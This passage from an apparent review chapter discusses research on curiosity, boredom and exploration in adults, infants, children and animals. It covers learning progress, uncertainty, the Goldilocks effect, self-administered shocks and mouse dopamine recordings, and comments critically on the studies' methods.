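*The Curious U* (2025) points out that the learning progress theory has no standard formula and that several mechanisms could count as progress-based. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the size of a change in performance should count, whether performance improves or worsens. If a character moves to a new spot and the errors jump from 5 to 30, Poli and colleagues' formula gives progress of −25, which should drive people away. Taking the absolute value gives +25, which should hold their attention, because there is now something new to learn. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between these interpretations.

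People sometimes avoid what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir and colleagues had 194 people play a card game with four tables, each holding two decks of cards in two colours. On each turn, participants chose between two of the tables and turned over a card there. They were later tested on which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. They earned 25 cents per correct answer and nothing for exploring. The test could come at any time after the first ten turns.

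Participants usually chose the table they were less certain about. Their uncertainty predicted their choices better than the number of cards they had seen or the expected information gain from the next card, which is harder to work out. When they knew very little about either table, however, they chose the one they knew better. The switch came when their uncertainty about the two tables added up to 1.28 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.39 nats for complete ignorance about two yes-or-no questions. At that point, someone equally unsure about both tables would be only about 66 per cent confident in their answer about each. Total uncertainty was higher than this in about a fifth of all choices.

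No simple exploration bonus predicts this reversal. The researchers suggest that people were saving mental effort, since it is easier to build up knowledge about one table than to keep track of two that are almost unknown. People who did well on the test tended both to approach uncertainty and to avoid it when it was extreme. But among people who approached uncertainty equally strongly, those who avoided extreme uncertainty more did somewhat worse.

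The best evidence for empowerment in humans comes from a commercial video game, *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine objects to make new ones, up to 720 in all. In 2023 Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed the records of 29,493 players. They found that players favoured combinations that were likely to work, and also objects that looked useful for making many further objects. The second preference disappeared in a version of the game where the researchers had removed the objects' recognisable meanings. Players evidently relied on what they already knew about the world, for instance that water goes into more things than a highly specialised object does. That fits the failure of naive empowerment in Gruaz's mazes, where the agents had no such knowledge.

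| Study | What people explored | What best described their choices | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | 61 linked pictures, 50 of them in a random region | Novelty | Information gain, surprise, optimism about rewards |
| Poli and colleagues | Three characters to predict | Learning progress for leaving; novelty and expected progress for the next choice | Random switching |
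| Ten and colleagues | Learning tasks of different difficulty | Success rate and learning progress together | Models without learning progress |
| Abir and colleagues | Four tables of cards | Uncertainty, except when it was extreme | Expected information gain, number of cards seen |
| Brändle and colleagues | Up to 720 objects to combine | Empowerment, alongside the chance of success | Models without empowerment |

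The studies disagree partly because each tested a different set of quantities (see the last column), and a quantity can only outperform the alternatives it is tested against. For example, none of the agents fitted to the picture maze sought empowerment, and Poli's group did not test surprise.

The tasks also differ in which quantities people could use. To track learning progress, people need feedback on their performance, which they got after every guess about a hiding place. In the picture maze, nobody asked them to predict anything, so they would have had to track their own performance. Novelty can have a strong effect only where there is plenty that is new, and three characters stop being new within minutes. To seek empowerment, people need some idea of what an object might be good for. In the card game, people knew a test was coming, so they had a practical reason to care about uncertainty.

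The layout may matter too. The path to the goal in the picture maze was a line, the layout that suited Gruaz's novelty-seeking agents. An experimenter could have the same people explore a line, a tree and a set of learnable games, then fit the same full set of models to their behavior in all three. Until someone does, the safest reading is that adults can respond to several of these quantities and that the task influences which one dominates.

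### Leaving the game that pays best

None of these experiments measured boredom. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* reports three experiments that either measured it or used tasks already known to cause it. Andra Geana, then a doctoral student at Princeton, ran them with her colleagues, and her thesis, *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (2015), gives further details.

In the first experiment, 25 students guessed the next number, between 0 and 100, from a virtual machine, and earned more points the closer they came. The game had three versions. In the learnable version, the numbers clustered around a hidden average, so students could improve their guesses. In the random version, every number was equally likely, so they could not improve. In the predictable version, the machine displayed the next number in advance, so a perfect score took no thought. Students rated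 their boredom repeatedly as they played.

The predictable game was the most boring, with an average rating of 80. The random game averaged 63 and the learnable game 41. Ratings for the random game started near those for the learnable one and ended near those for the predictable one. Geana suggests that students needed several trials to realise there was nothing to learn. The theories of boredom described earlier predict the same for random material. However, boredom rose over time at a similar rate in all three games, so learning within a game can't be the only influence on boredom.

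In the second experiment, students could leave a game at any time by pressing a reset button. A game lasted up to 100 trials, and the next one was equally likely to be predictable, learnable or random. The session lasted about 50 minutes regardless of how many games they played. No student followed the strategy that would have earned the most, which was to stay in every predictable game to the end and leave the others as soon as possible. Students stayed longest in the learnable games and left the predictable ones about as early as the random ones.

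By leaving, the students gave up about $1 to $2 of a possible $7 bonus. Geana doubts that larger sums would have changed this, citing a pilot in which people quit a monotonous monitoring task early even when offered as much as $40. The thesis gives few details of the pilot, so the pilot is weak support. The main result still shows that students would give up a little money to leave a task that had become perfectly easy.

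It is less clear that students left the predictable game because it gave them no information. The game had nothing to learn, but it also had no challenge or suspense, since students only copied a number from the screen. They also had little left to learn in the second half of a learnable game, yet they found it less boring than the predictable game. Geana thinks they may have been reluctant to move the rating slider far. Another explanation is that making a guess that might be wrong is more engaging than copying, even when the guess teaches nothing.

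Geana also offers a model in which leaving early can help. If the hidden averages of all the games come from one common distribution, sampling many games improves the first guess in each new one. The model predicts short stays at first and longer ones later, as players learn the distribution. In the second experiment, students did the opposite, leaving sooner in the last ten games than in the first ten. Geana notes that this experiment did not meet the model's assumptions, and she reports a better match in a later archery game, with 20 participants, that was designed to meet them. Still, the students with the reset button seemed to be getting fed up rather than refining a strategy.

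The third experiment provided the evidence, discussed earlier, that boredom depends on what else is available. Forty students played the same 20-minute game of choosing between two simulated slot machines, knowing what they would do afterwards. Ten expected to watch an entertaining video, ten to count the words in an article on mathematical typography, and the rest to play a colour-matching game or more slot machines. Those waiting for the video rated the slot machines as more boring than did those waiting to count words.

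Students who rated the game as more boring also chose the lesser-known machine more often in games with six choices left, but not in games with one. This suggests that bored people explore more when the information can still be useful, since restlessness alone should have affected the single choices as well. But this is a correlation, so boredom may not be the cause. Students who like to experiment may also get bored easily, whatever the task.

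These results rest on small samples, and the reporting is careless in places. For the second experiment, Geana and colleagues describe 20 participants but report a paired test as t(23). The number in brackets should be one less than the number of participants, which implies 24. The thesis repeats t(23) without saying how many people took part. They also state that students were more likely to leave after a single trial in the predictable game than in either of the others, but then report no difference between the predictable and random games on that measure. In the third experiment, they compare two groups of different people using a test meant for repeated measurements of the same people. The broad findings are plausible, but they need a larger replication before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

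### Two dull buttons

Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, used larger samples and an even duller task. Participants chose between two buttons 300 times. One button always showed the same picture, and the other drew from a library of 449. Neither button paid anything. Within a few dozen choices, people were pressing the varied button about 80 per cent of the time. The same happened when the buttons played spoken words, so the preference isn't specific to pictures.

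Average boredom rose from 35 to 91 per cent of the scale among the 201 people who rated it before and after the task. In one group of 49, people who felt more bored also avoided the monotonous button more. The researchers tested this again in a separate group of 53 and found a correlation of 0.32, so boredom and avoidance shared about a tenth of their variation.

In a further experiment, 148 people worked through 13 pairs of libraries containing between 1 and 64 pictures. If only the ratio between the libraries mattered, 8 pictures against 1 should produce the same preference as 64 against 8. In fact, 8 against 1 produced a much stronger one. The researchers explain this by the entropy of what each person had actually seen from a button:

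H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of that button's presses that brought up picture *i*. A button with one picture always has an entropy of 0. After 20 presses, a button with 8 pictures has an entropy of about 2.7 bits. A button with 64 pictures would eventually reach 6 bits, but after 20 presses it can have shown at most 20 different pictures, and its entropy is about 4.0 bits. At that point the gap is 2.7 bits for 8 against 1 but only 1.3 bits for 64 against 8, although both gaps would end up at 3 bits if people went on long enough. When the researchers plotted choices against this gap in experienced entropy, the results for small and large libraries fell on the same curve.

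A model that combined the entropy gap with each person's habitual preference for the left or right button predicted up to 77 per cent of choices. When the libraries were the same size, it still predicted about 60 per cent, mostly from these habits. Entropy was the strongest influence the researchers measured, but people's choices also depended a good deal on factors unrelated to variety.

Seiler and colleagues call entropy a measure of information gain, but in the terms used here it is closer to average surprise, because a random series of unrelated pictures gives people very little to learn. The result therefore fits the picture maze, where people also kept returning to pictures in random order. It fits the number game less well, because students there found randomness less boring than perfect predictability but found a learnable pattern the least boring of all. The buttons offered no such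 pattern, so this task can't show whether people would have preferred learning to variety alone.

The researchers also argue that boredom rather than curiosity drove the choices, because people rated the task as unpleasant and unexciting, as they did imagined boredom, but rated imagined curiosity as pleasant and exciting. However, a dull experiment can put someone in a bad mood and still leave them curious about the next picture. With only two buttons, avoiding the monotonous one and seeking the varied one lead to the same choice, as they did for the simulated rat before it had room D. A third button that always showed one picture, different from the first button's, would help separate the two motives. People driven only by boredom with the first picture might switch to the third button now and then, whereas novelty-seekers should go directly to the button with the large library.

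### Shocks in an empty room

If boredom is unpleasant in itself, people might accept something else unpleasant to relieve it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported the best-known test of this in *Science* in 2014. They let participants try several stimuli, including an electric shock, and asked how much they would pay to avoid each one. Each participant then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think, though they could press a button to receive the same shock. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

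Newspapers overstated this result when they reported that people would rather hurt themselves than think. Apart from that one man, most people who used the button gave themselves only a few shocks in a quarter of an hour, and somebody desperate to escape boredom would presumably press it more often. Kieran Fox and colleagues also pointed out in a commentary that average enjoyment of sitting and thinking in Wilson's studies was close to the middle of the scale. Many participants found the time alone neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

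The experiment also had no comparison group with the same button and something interesting to do. People may have pressed it because the researchers had just drawn their attention to it, or to check whether it still felt as bad as before. In 2015, Remco Havermans, Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues in the Netherlands made this comparison by giving a shock button to people watching either a documentary or one short clip from it, repeated for an hour. People shocked themselves more during the repeated clip. In a second study, in 2016, a boring film increased the shocks but a sad one did not, which rules out the idea that any bad mood has this effect. The button's presence can't explain the differences either, since every condition included it. These studies are much better evidence than the original experiment that boredom leads people to shock themselves, although the samples were small.

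In 2019 Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues ran the largest replication of Wilson's work, asking 2,557 people in 11 countries either to entertain themselves with their thoughts or to do something alone, such as reading or watching a video. In every country, those given an activity enjoyed themselves more than those asked to think, though the size of the difference varied. This confirms that many people find thinking a poor pastime, but the study left out the electric shocks, so it did not test whether they would choose pain over thinking.

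Curiosity is the main rival explanation. In a 2016 study, Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left people in a waiting room with prank pens, some of which gave a shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them than when the pens were labeled. Boredom alone can't explain the difference, because the wait was the same in both cases. Wilson's group had tried to remove curiosity by letting everyone feel the shock beforehand. That removes most of the uncertainty about the sensation, but perhaps not about what pressing the button oneself would be like.

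Johnny Lau, Kou Murayama and colleagues measured how willing people were to risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. In experiments published in 2020, they showed people short films of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the secret to each one. A wheel of fortune then showed the chances of winning a gamble. People could decline the gamble, or accept it knowing that winning would reveal the secret and losing would mean a shock. They were more likely to accept when they were more curious and when the risk was lower. The researchers found the same pattern with trivia questions, and with food when people were hungry.

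The secret of a magic trick is of no use in the rest of the experiment, so the value of information for later rewards can't explain the gamble, though a general habit of finding things out still could. People wanted one particular answer and accepted a risk to get it, which Berlyne called specific exploration. This is quite different from Wilson's experiment, in which people in an empty room pressed a button that was their only source of stimulation.

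### Days with almost nothing to see or hear

The shock experiments lasted an hour at most. In the early 1950s, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott, of Donald Hebb's psychology department at McGill University in Montreal, ran an experiment that lasted days. They paid 22 male students $20 a day, far more than the students could usually earn, to lie on a bed in a small lighted room. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes. Gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a foam pillow and the hum of machinery masked most sounds. The students could get up only to eat and use the toilet.

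At first the students slept. Then they became restless and eager for any kind of stimulation, and few lasted longer than two or three days, despite the pay. The researchers offered recordings that the students would normally have ignored, including an old stock-market report and a talk for young children about the dangers of alcohol. Some asked to hear the same recording over and over. Several also had trouble concentrating and began to see things that weren't there.

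Expectation probably produced some of these symptoms. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in an ordinary room for four hours with no real deprivation. Half of them first went through an alarming routine with a medical interview, a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. They showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation than the other half, who had been told they were a control group. This is a good reason to distrust the more dramatic reports from such studies. Expectation is less likely to explain why students asked for the stock-market report, because nobody would expect that to be a symptom of mental breakdown.

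Those requests help to separate boredom from novelty-seeking, because a recording the students had already heard several times offered almost no novelty and nothing to learn. An aversion to having no stimulation would explain why they still wanted to hear it, whereas a bonus for novelty would not.

People deprived of stimulation prefer variety when they can choose. In 1961 Austin Jones and two colleagues kept people in the dark for hours and let them press buttons that produced short series of coloured lights, some in a regular pattern and others harder to predict. People pressed more for the less predictable series, and the longer they had been in the dark, the more they wanted them. The students in Mainz who pressed the varied button made a similar choice. Learning progress is an unlikely explanation for the preference in the 1961 experiment, because the lights meant nothing and there was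 no skill to improve.

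## Studies of infants and children

Infants have had much less time than adults to form a habit of seeking novelty, so studying them can provide better evidence of whether people seek novelty or information from the start. But infants can't rate their boredom or explain why they picked up a toy, so researchers have to infer their motives from where they look, when they look away and what they do with objects.

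### What a look away can mean

In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant faces a screen or a small stage, and each trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time, often two seconds. If the same thing appears trial after trial, looking times fall, a decline psychologists call *habituation*. If looking times rise again when something new appears, the infant must have noticed the difference.

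An infant who looks away from a display may be bored because there is nothing left to learn from it, overloaded because it is too hard to follow, or tired. If a new display renews the infant's interest, tiredness is a less likely explanation, since a tired infant should soon look away from the new display too. The infant could still have been either bored or overloaded, because a change might be welcome in both cases.

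The speed of habituation is also an imperfect measure of boredom, since an infant may look away early because it learns quickly. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, cite earlier evidence that habituation speed is related to how fast infants process information, but not to how strongly informative events attract them.

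Infants may also see less in a display than adults do. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* reports that the number of edges in a picture affected looking time in older infants but not in younger ones. The younger infants may have liked complexity just as much but been unable to make out some of the edges.

Researchers also observe free play in children who can handle objects, recording what a child touches, how many different things the child tries and when the child stops. It is as hard to tell why a child stops playing as why a child looks away.

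### Neither too simple nor too surprising

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) tried to separate boredom from overload by calculating how predictable each event was. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched 42 short animations. In each one, a patterned screen repeatedly rose and fell in front of a space that might contain an object, such as a toy fire truck. The object was always there on the first reveal, then appeared with a fixed probability that differed between animations. An animation ended when the infant looked away for one second.

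The researchers modelled an ideal observer who assigns a probability of (*C* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to an outcome seen *C* times in *n* reveals. If the truck has appeared in ten reveals in a row, seeing it again gives 0.13 bits of surprise, and seeing an empty space gives 3.6 bits. Infants were least likely to look away from events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, equivalent to a probability of 0.42. They looked away more often from events that were more predictable or more surprising.

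A second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three objects pop up from three boxes, produced the same U-shaped curve, but the size of the effect differed. In the first experiment, an event one standard deviation from the average surprise was only 5 per cent more likely than an average event to make the infant look away, and the result was barely statistically significant. In the second, the figure was 43 per cent when the observer model also tracked which object tended to follow which.

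As infants tired in the second experiment, their chance of looking away at any moment rose by about 3 per cent with each new animation. Kidd and colleagues call this effect small compared with that of surprise. But if the increase compounds over 32 animations, infants were more than twice as likely to look away at any moment in the last as in the first. The animations were in random order, so tiredness can't easily explain the U-shape.

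The analysis didn't allow for differences between individual infants, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The researchers also discarded trials in which an infant watched fewer than four events, because the infant would have had too little to base expectations on. This is sensible, but it removes the trials in which infants lost interest fastest. *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* extended the work to sounds, which is encouraging, but it isn't an independent replication because it came from the same group.

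The curve is evidence against a simple reward for surprise, since an infant with such a reward would keep watching the most improbable events. The reason infants look away is less clear. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very improbable event may take too much effort to remember, or may be a sign that the sequence can't be learned. Adults in Abir's card game behaved somewhat similarly, avoiding the tables they knew least about.

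### Staying where there is something to learn

In 2020 Poli and colleagues tested whether infants follow information gain instead. De Boer's group reused the task and describes it. A shape appeared in the centre of a screen and then in one of four places around the centre. In each sequence of up to 15 trials, the shape appeared in one particular place in 100, 80 or 60 per cent of trials. If the infant looked away for more than a second, the sequence stopped and a new one began when the infant looked back.

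Surprise and information gain can move in opposite directions in this task. Before the first trial, each place has a probability of 25 per cent. In an example from de Boer and colleagues, the shape's first appearance raises one place to 40 per cent and lowers the others to 20. By the formula used earlier, this appearance has a surprise of 2 bits and an information gain of 0.07 bits. Suppose that after ten trials the shape has appeared six times in one place, twice in another and once in each of the remaining two. If it next appears in one of those last two places, the surprise rises to 2.8 bits but the information gain falls to 0.016 bits, because one more trial hardly changes an estimate based on ten.

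In the 2020 study, information gain predicted eight-month-olds' looking better than surprise or predictability did. The infants looked longer when they could learn more from a trial, and tended to look away once the sequence stopped being informative. The later study used data from the same infants and 40 others who had done the same task, and followed up 60 of them. Information gain again predicted how long they looked, and surprise had no clear effect. But less predictable sequences also held their attention longer, unlike in the 2020 study. Because the two samples overlap, the agreement on information gain is only a partial replication.

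These findings don't fit easily with the U-shaped curve. When the fire truck is missing after ten appearances, the empty space changes an ideal observer's predictions by 0.032 bits, about eighty times as much as another appearance would. An infant seeking information gain should keep watching, yet Kidd's infants tended to turn away from this kind of event. Infants may respond to what they expect to learn next, in which case the violation of a well-supported expectation could suggest to them that the sequence isn't worth following. Or the two tasks may place different demands on them. An experiment to test these explanations would need to vary surprise and expected learning separately in the same infants.

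De Boer and colleagues also gave the children an intelligence test at three and a half. In a flexible statistical model, sensitivity to information gain in infancy explained 22 per cent of the variation in IQ. However, their preregistered linear model showed no relation, and the link appeared mainly among the 20 most sensitive infants. Most of the families were highly educated. The result is not yet good evidence that curious babies become more intelligent children, but it justifies testing a larger and more varied group.

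### Objects that break the rules

Infants also look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a ball hovering in mid-air. Sceptics have argued that such events may simply look more unusual. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, compared the effects of perceptual and conceptual novelty across 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. In one study, infants repeatedly watched a figure jump over a barrier, which was then changed so that the jump was inefficient. The familiar jump was now conceptually novel because it no longer made sense, while a new, efficient path was only perceptually novel.

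On average, infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the new but sensible event than at the last familiar one, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. They looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the sensible one, an effect of 0.29. The preference for the unexpected was weaker in studies of older infants, but the preference for visual novelty didn't change with age. Visual novelty had a larger effect in experiments that waited for each infant to habituate, but unexpectedness didn't. So a single novelty reward probably can't explain both preferences. The estimated effect of unexpectedness may be a little too high, because one of two tests suggested that small studies with weak results are missing from the literature.

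Other people's reactions also affect what infants find unexpected. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An adult drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and reacted to it before showing it to the infant. Infants looked longer at an improbable colour than at a probable one when the adult had looked unsurprised, but this difference vanished or reversed when the adult had looked surprised. The infants had apparently used the adult's face to revise what they expected to see.

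Longer looking doesn't show that infants want to find anything out. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from Stahl and Feigenson (2015), who tested 110 infants aged 11 months in *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*. Some infants saw an object apparently pass through a solid wall. When given that object and a new one, they mostly explored the first, while infants who had seen the wall stop the object preferred the new one. The infants' actions also matched what they had seen, since they tended to bang an object that had seemed to go through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float. They also learned more about the surprising objects.

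A count bonus would favour the new object in both groups. But banging and dropping might only be attempts to make the event happen again, or surprise might make infants more active in general. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) tested whether infants were looking for an explanation. The researchers first repeated the wall event with 46 infants about 11 months old. Each infant then had 30 seconds with the object and a new toy, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at each while touching it. The infants again explored the object more if it had seemed to go through the wall.

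In the next experiment, the researchers turned the wall round after the event to reveal a large hole. The extra exploration disappeared, both in this experiment and in a repeat with a new group of infants. The longer infants looked at the hole, the more they ignored the object afterwards. Infants in the first experiment had also seen the wall turned round, so the extra time alone can't explain the change.

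This is good evidence for what Berlyne called specific exploration, in infants too young to have learned much about what explanations are useful for. The infants went back to the object only while it might still hold an answer, which bears on the objection that intrinsic rewards send an agent back to whatever aroused its curiosity. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) treat such results as support for looking time as a measure, because the events that hold infants' gaze also guide what they do. The main limitation is that the original study and this replication come from the same laboratory. A 2025 paper by Cao and colleagues, included in the laboratory's list of publications, *Surprise-Induced Learning*, extends the effect on learning to violations of social expectations. Sim and Xu had earlier found that 13-month-olds spent more time reaching into a box that had yielded an improbable sample of balls.

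### Do children explore more than adults?

Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that humans evolved a long, protected childhood partly because it gives them time to explore before they have to provide for themselves. On this view, children should explore more than adults even when they lose something by doing so.

Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik compared how children and adults explore in a study published in 2022, using a task with a learning trap. Players won or lost stars by trying different kinds of block on a machine. Someone who avoids every block that resembles a losing one is safe from further losses, but may never learn which combination of features is bad. Children of preschool and early school age tried more blocks than adults did when they might lose stars, and learned the true rule better. In one of the experiments, the children predicted,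 as adults did, that exploring would lose them stars, so their exploration wasn't simply due to overlooking the losses. They may still have cared less about stars than the adults did.

Choosing an option with a lower expected score can also be a mistake. Suppose a player expects 50 points from square A on a game board and 45 from square B, but knows much less about B. The player may choose B to gain information, which researchers call *directed exploration*, but may also be choosing partly at random or have forgotten how many points A gave. Adding a third square, C, helps to distinguish these explanations if it also gives about 45 points but is as well known as A. A directed explorer should choose B more often than C, while a player choosing partly at random should choose them equally often.

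Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, analysed the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55 on a board where neighbouring squares paid similar amounts. Their model gives square *x* the value

V(x) = m(x) + β s(x)

where m(x) is the payoff the player expects and s(x) is the player's uncertainty about it. The player chooses a square with a probability proportional to exp[V(x)/τ]. A larger β means more directed exploration, and a larger τ means more random choices. A further parameter sets how far the player generalises from one square to its neighbours.

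If B's uncertainty is 15 and A's is 5, a β of 1 makes B worth 60 and A worth 55, so the player usually picks B. With β at 0, the player still picks B 27 per cent of the time if τ is 5, and 48 per cent if τ is 50.

Giron and colleagues found that younger children gave more weight to uncertainty, chose more randomly and generalised less. All three changed quickly during childhood and levelled off in adulthood. Development therefore involves more than the loss of randomness implied by a common comparison with cooling metal. But τ, the model's measure of random choice, also includes whatever the rest of the model can't explain, such as slips, distraction and the weaker control that researchers also study in attention-deficit disorder. A high τ in a six-year-old therefore doesn't show that the child is choosing randomly in order to learn. Choices on the last turn could help to distinguish exploration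 from slips, as they did with the simulated rats, because exploring to learn is pointless by then but a slip is just as likely.

Other evidence suggests that young children have some such control over their exploration. *What's in the Box?* reports three experiments in which preschoolers' willingness to explore depended on what they expected to find, what the possible outcomes were, and whether exploring would improve what they knew. *Comparative curiosity* offered children and great apes a choice between a transparent cup and an opaque one. Most children chose the opaque cup at first, even when nobody had told them to find rewards, while the apes mostly chose the transparent one. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* found that children explored new activities and those from which they could learn most, but the children who performed worse were more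 drawn to familiar activities.

In some settings, older children vary their behaviour more than younger ones. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) reports that in free play, older children switched more between the things a toy could do, got stuck less on any one of them, and stopped playing sooner. The pattern came mainly from tasks with unfamiliar toys. Older children may stop sooner because they have already found out what the toy does or because they get bored more easily, but when they stop doesn't show which.

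### Games with needless costs

Children also make things harder for themselves in play, such as by taking the long way round or crossing a room without touching the floor. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) found that four- and five-year-olds acted efficiently when they had to fetch or search for something for a practical purpose, but went to unnecessary effort when the task was playful. Poor planning can't explain this, because children of the same age planned well enough in the practical version.

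Another of their experiments showed that children take inefficient behaviour as a sign that someone is playing. That leaves open a social explanation. A child invited to play may act inefficiently because that is what playing looks like, especially when an adult is watching.

An information reward could explain some of the needless effort children put in. Suppose a sticker is worth 1 to a child and each step subtracts 0.1. Walking to the sticker in two steps yields 0.8, while hopping between cushions takes six steps and yields 0.4. The child will hop if the information reward for hopping is more than the difference of 0.4. Hopping is hard at first, so the child may well have something to learn from it. But the information reward should shrink as the child masters hopping, and then the child should walk.

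Once a child has chosen the goal of not touching the floor, touching it counts as failing, although nothing bad happens. A programmer could model this by giving a learning agent a temporary reward of 0.5 for arriving without touching the floor. The reward would remain available until the game ended, however well the agent had learned the route.

Learning progress could still determine which game a child plays and when the child drops it, as it does in artificial agents that choose among goals their designers have defined. The robot on the play mat could discover that biting a toy was interesting, but it had no way to invent a rule against biting it. An information reward can rank possible goals, but something else has to propose them and make the learner value them for a while.

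In a 2020 review, *Play, Curiosity, and Cognition*, Chu and Schulz suggested that inventing goals might be useful because there are too many possible ideas and plans to search through, and an invented problem narrows the search. For example, someone trying to cross a room on cushions has a reason to think about distances and balance that someone walking across doesn't have. The proposal is hard to test because the benefit may come much later and in a different task. It also doesn't explain how children invent goals.

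Researchers could test whether a separate mechanism is needed by letting children practise reaching a sticker under an arbitrary rule until they stop improving, then leaving them alone with a shorter route to it. If the children kept following the rule for a while, an information reward would be a poor explanation. If they made the rule harder, for example by hopping backwards, learning progress could explain why they preferred the harder game but not how they thought of it.

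## Animal behaviour and brain recordings

Researchers can keep an animal in a bare cage for months, record from its neurons, or switch off part of its brain. They can't do any of this to a child, so animal experiments can test causes that children's looking times and free play only suggest. But an animal can't report that it is bored, so researchers need to define boredom by behaviour alone.

### Mink in bare cages

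An animal that lies still in a bare cage might be bored, apathetic or depressed. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) mention a group of piglets that one paper called bored and another apathetic, largely because of the same behaviour. They proposed telling these states apart by offering animals many kinds of stimulus. A bored animal lacks stimulation, so it should take more interest than usual in everything, even unpleasant things, while an apathetic animal should take less. An animal with *anhedonia*, the loss of pleasure that is a core symptom of depression, should lose interest in rewards but react normally to unpleasant things.

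Including unpleasant stimuli also helps to rule out stress as an explanation. Stress can make the brain's reward system more sensitive, so a stressed animal might go after treats more eagerly without being bored, but that sensitivity would give it no reason to approach something it disliked.

Meagher and Mason tested 29 mink after about seven months in one of two kinds of housing. Sixteen lived in plain wire cages with a nest box. The other 13 had the same cages plus a tunnel to a larger cage with running water, shelves and toys. The researchers presented ten stimuli, including unpleasant ones such as puffs of air and a handling glove, neutral ones such as a maraca and a scented candle, and a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase.

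The mink in plain cages touched all three kinds of stimulus sooner than the other mink. They also spent longer facing and touching the stimuli, though the difference was statistically clear only for neutral stimuli. They ate more treats but no more of their ordinary food, so hunger is an unlikely reason. They showed about as many signs of fear as the other mink. These results fit boredom and are the opposite of what would be expected from apathy.

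When the researchers ignored the three categories, all the differences became highly significant. This second analysis deserves less weight because its degrees of freedom, between 181 and 207, suggest that it treated repeated tests of one mink as tests of different animals. The difference in treats was also no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The result fits a general appetite for stimulation better than a novelty bonus. Both groups already knew the handling glove, and the effect of housing on touching did not clearly differ between stimuli. Novelty-seeking could still explain part of the result. The mink with toys had received new objects every month, so a maraca may have been less novel to them, and they had other things to do.

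*Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) cites studies in which mink and ferrets sought more stimulation when they had less to do. It also describes older observations of animals that seemed to tire of a task. Alex, a grey parrot trained to name objects, would perform perfectly in early sessions, then start making errors and asking for food, water or his cage. Rhesus monkeys that had mastered sequences of button presses later made consistent errors, apparently to trigger a 30-minute break. However, they did this mostly when rewards were scarce or they had eaten their fill, so they may simply have stopped wanting the food.

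Burn and colleagues tried to produce boredom in rats within 20 minutes. Twenty rats each did two versions of a task in which they dug for a food reward in one of two bowls, ten times in a row. The flavour, the digging material and the objects marking the bowls changed every time in the varied version and stayed the same in the monotonous one. The rats had learned in training that climbing onto a box got them taken home. Near the end of the session, they touched or pushed this box about 3.4 times a minute in the monotonous version and 2.3 times in the varied one.

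No other measure differed clearly between the versions, and the rats kept eating the rewards throughout. Three rats jumped out of the arena, all during the varied version, so their data are missing from the end of those sessions. This may have made the varied version look calmer than it was. Burn and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too short or not dull enough, or that being alone in the arena stressed the rats. The experiment offers only slight support for boredom in rats.

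### Mice that blow air in their own faces

Yawata, Shikano and colleagues (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*, adapted the human electric-shock experiments for mice. They put a mouse in a small chamber, where it got a puff of air in the face if it poked its nose into a hole in the wall. In a separate test, mice stayed out of a dark room to avoid such puffs, so the puffs were unpleasant.

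In one experiment, 23 mice alternated between 15-minute sessions in an empty chamber and in one with a ladder and a seesaw. Both chambers had a hole that delivered air puffs, and the mice poked it 2.1 times as often in the empty one. With no toys, they may just have had more time to poke. Mice whose hole delivered no puffs also poked more in the empty chamber, and they poked more overall than the mice that got puffs. But the proportional increase from the toy chamber to the empty one was larger with puffs, though this difference was barely significant. In another version with two holes, mice made a larger share of their pokes at the hole with puffs when the chamber was empty, but this version used only five mice. The evidence that mice wanted the puff itself is therefore only suggestive.

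A novelty bonus explains the behaviour poorly. The mice had already experienced the puffs the day before, and in the empty chamber they poked more as the session went on, whereas a novelty bonus would have faded. The McGill students similarly asked to hear the same dull recording again.

Yawata and colleagues also measured *dopamine*, a chemical messenger that neuroscientists associate with learning from reward. They measured it in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. When a puff came without a poke, dopamine rose briefly and then dropped below its usual level. When the mouse poked the hole to get a puff, dopamine rose more, starting before the poke, and then dropped by a similar amount. Dopamine did not change when the mouse poked a hole that did nothing. The researchers conclude that anticipating the puff may be rewarding even though the puff itself remains unpleasant.

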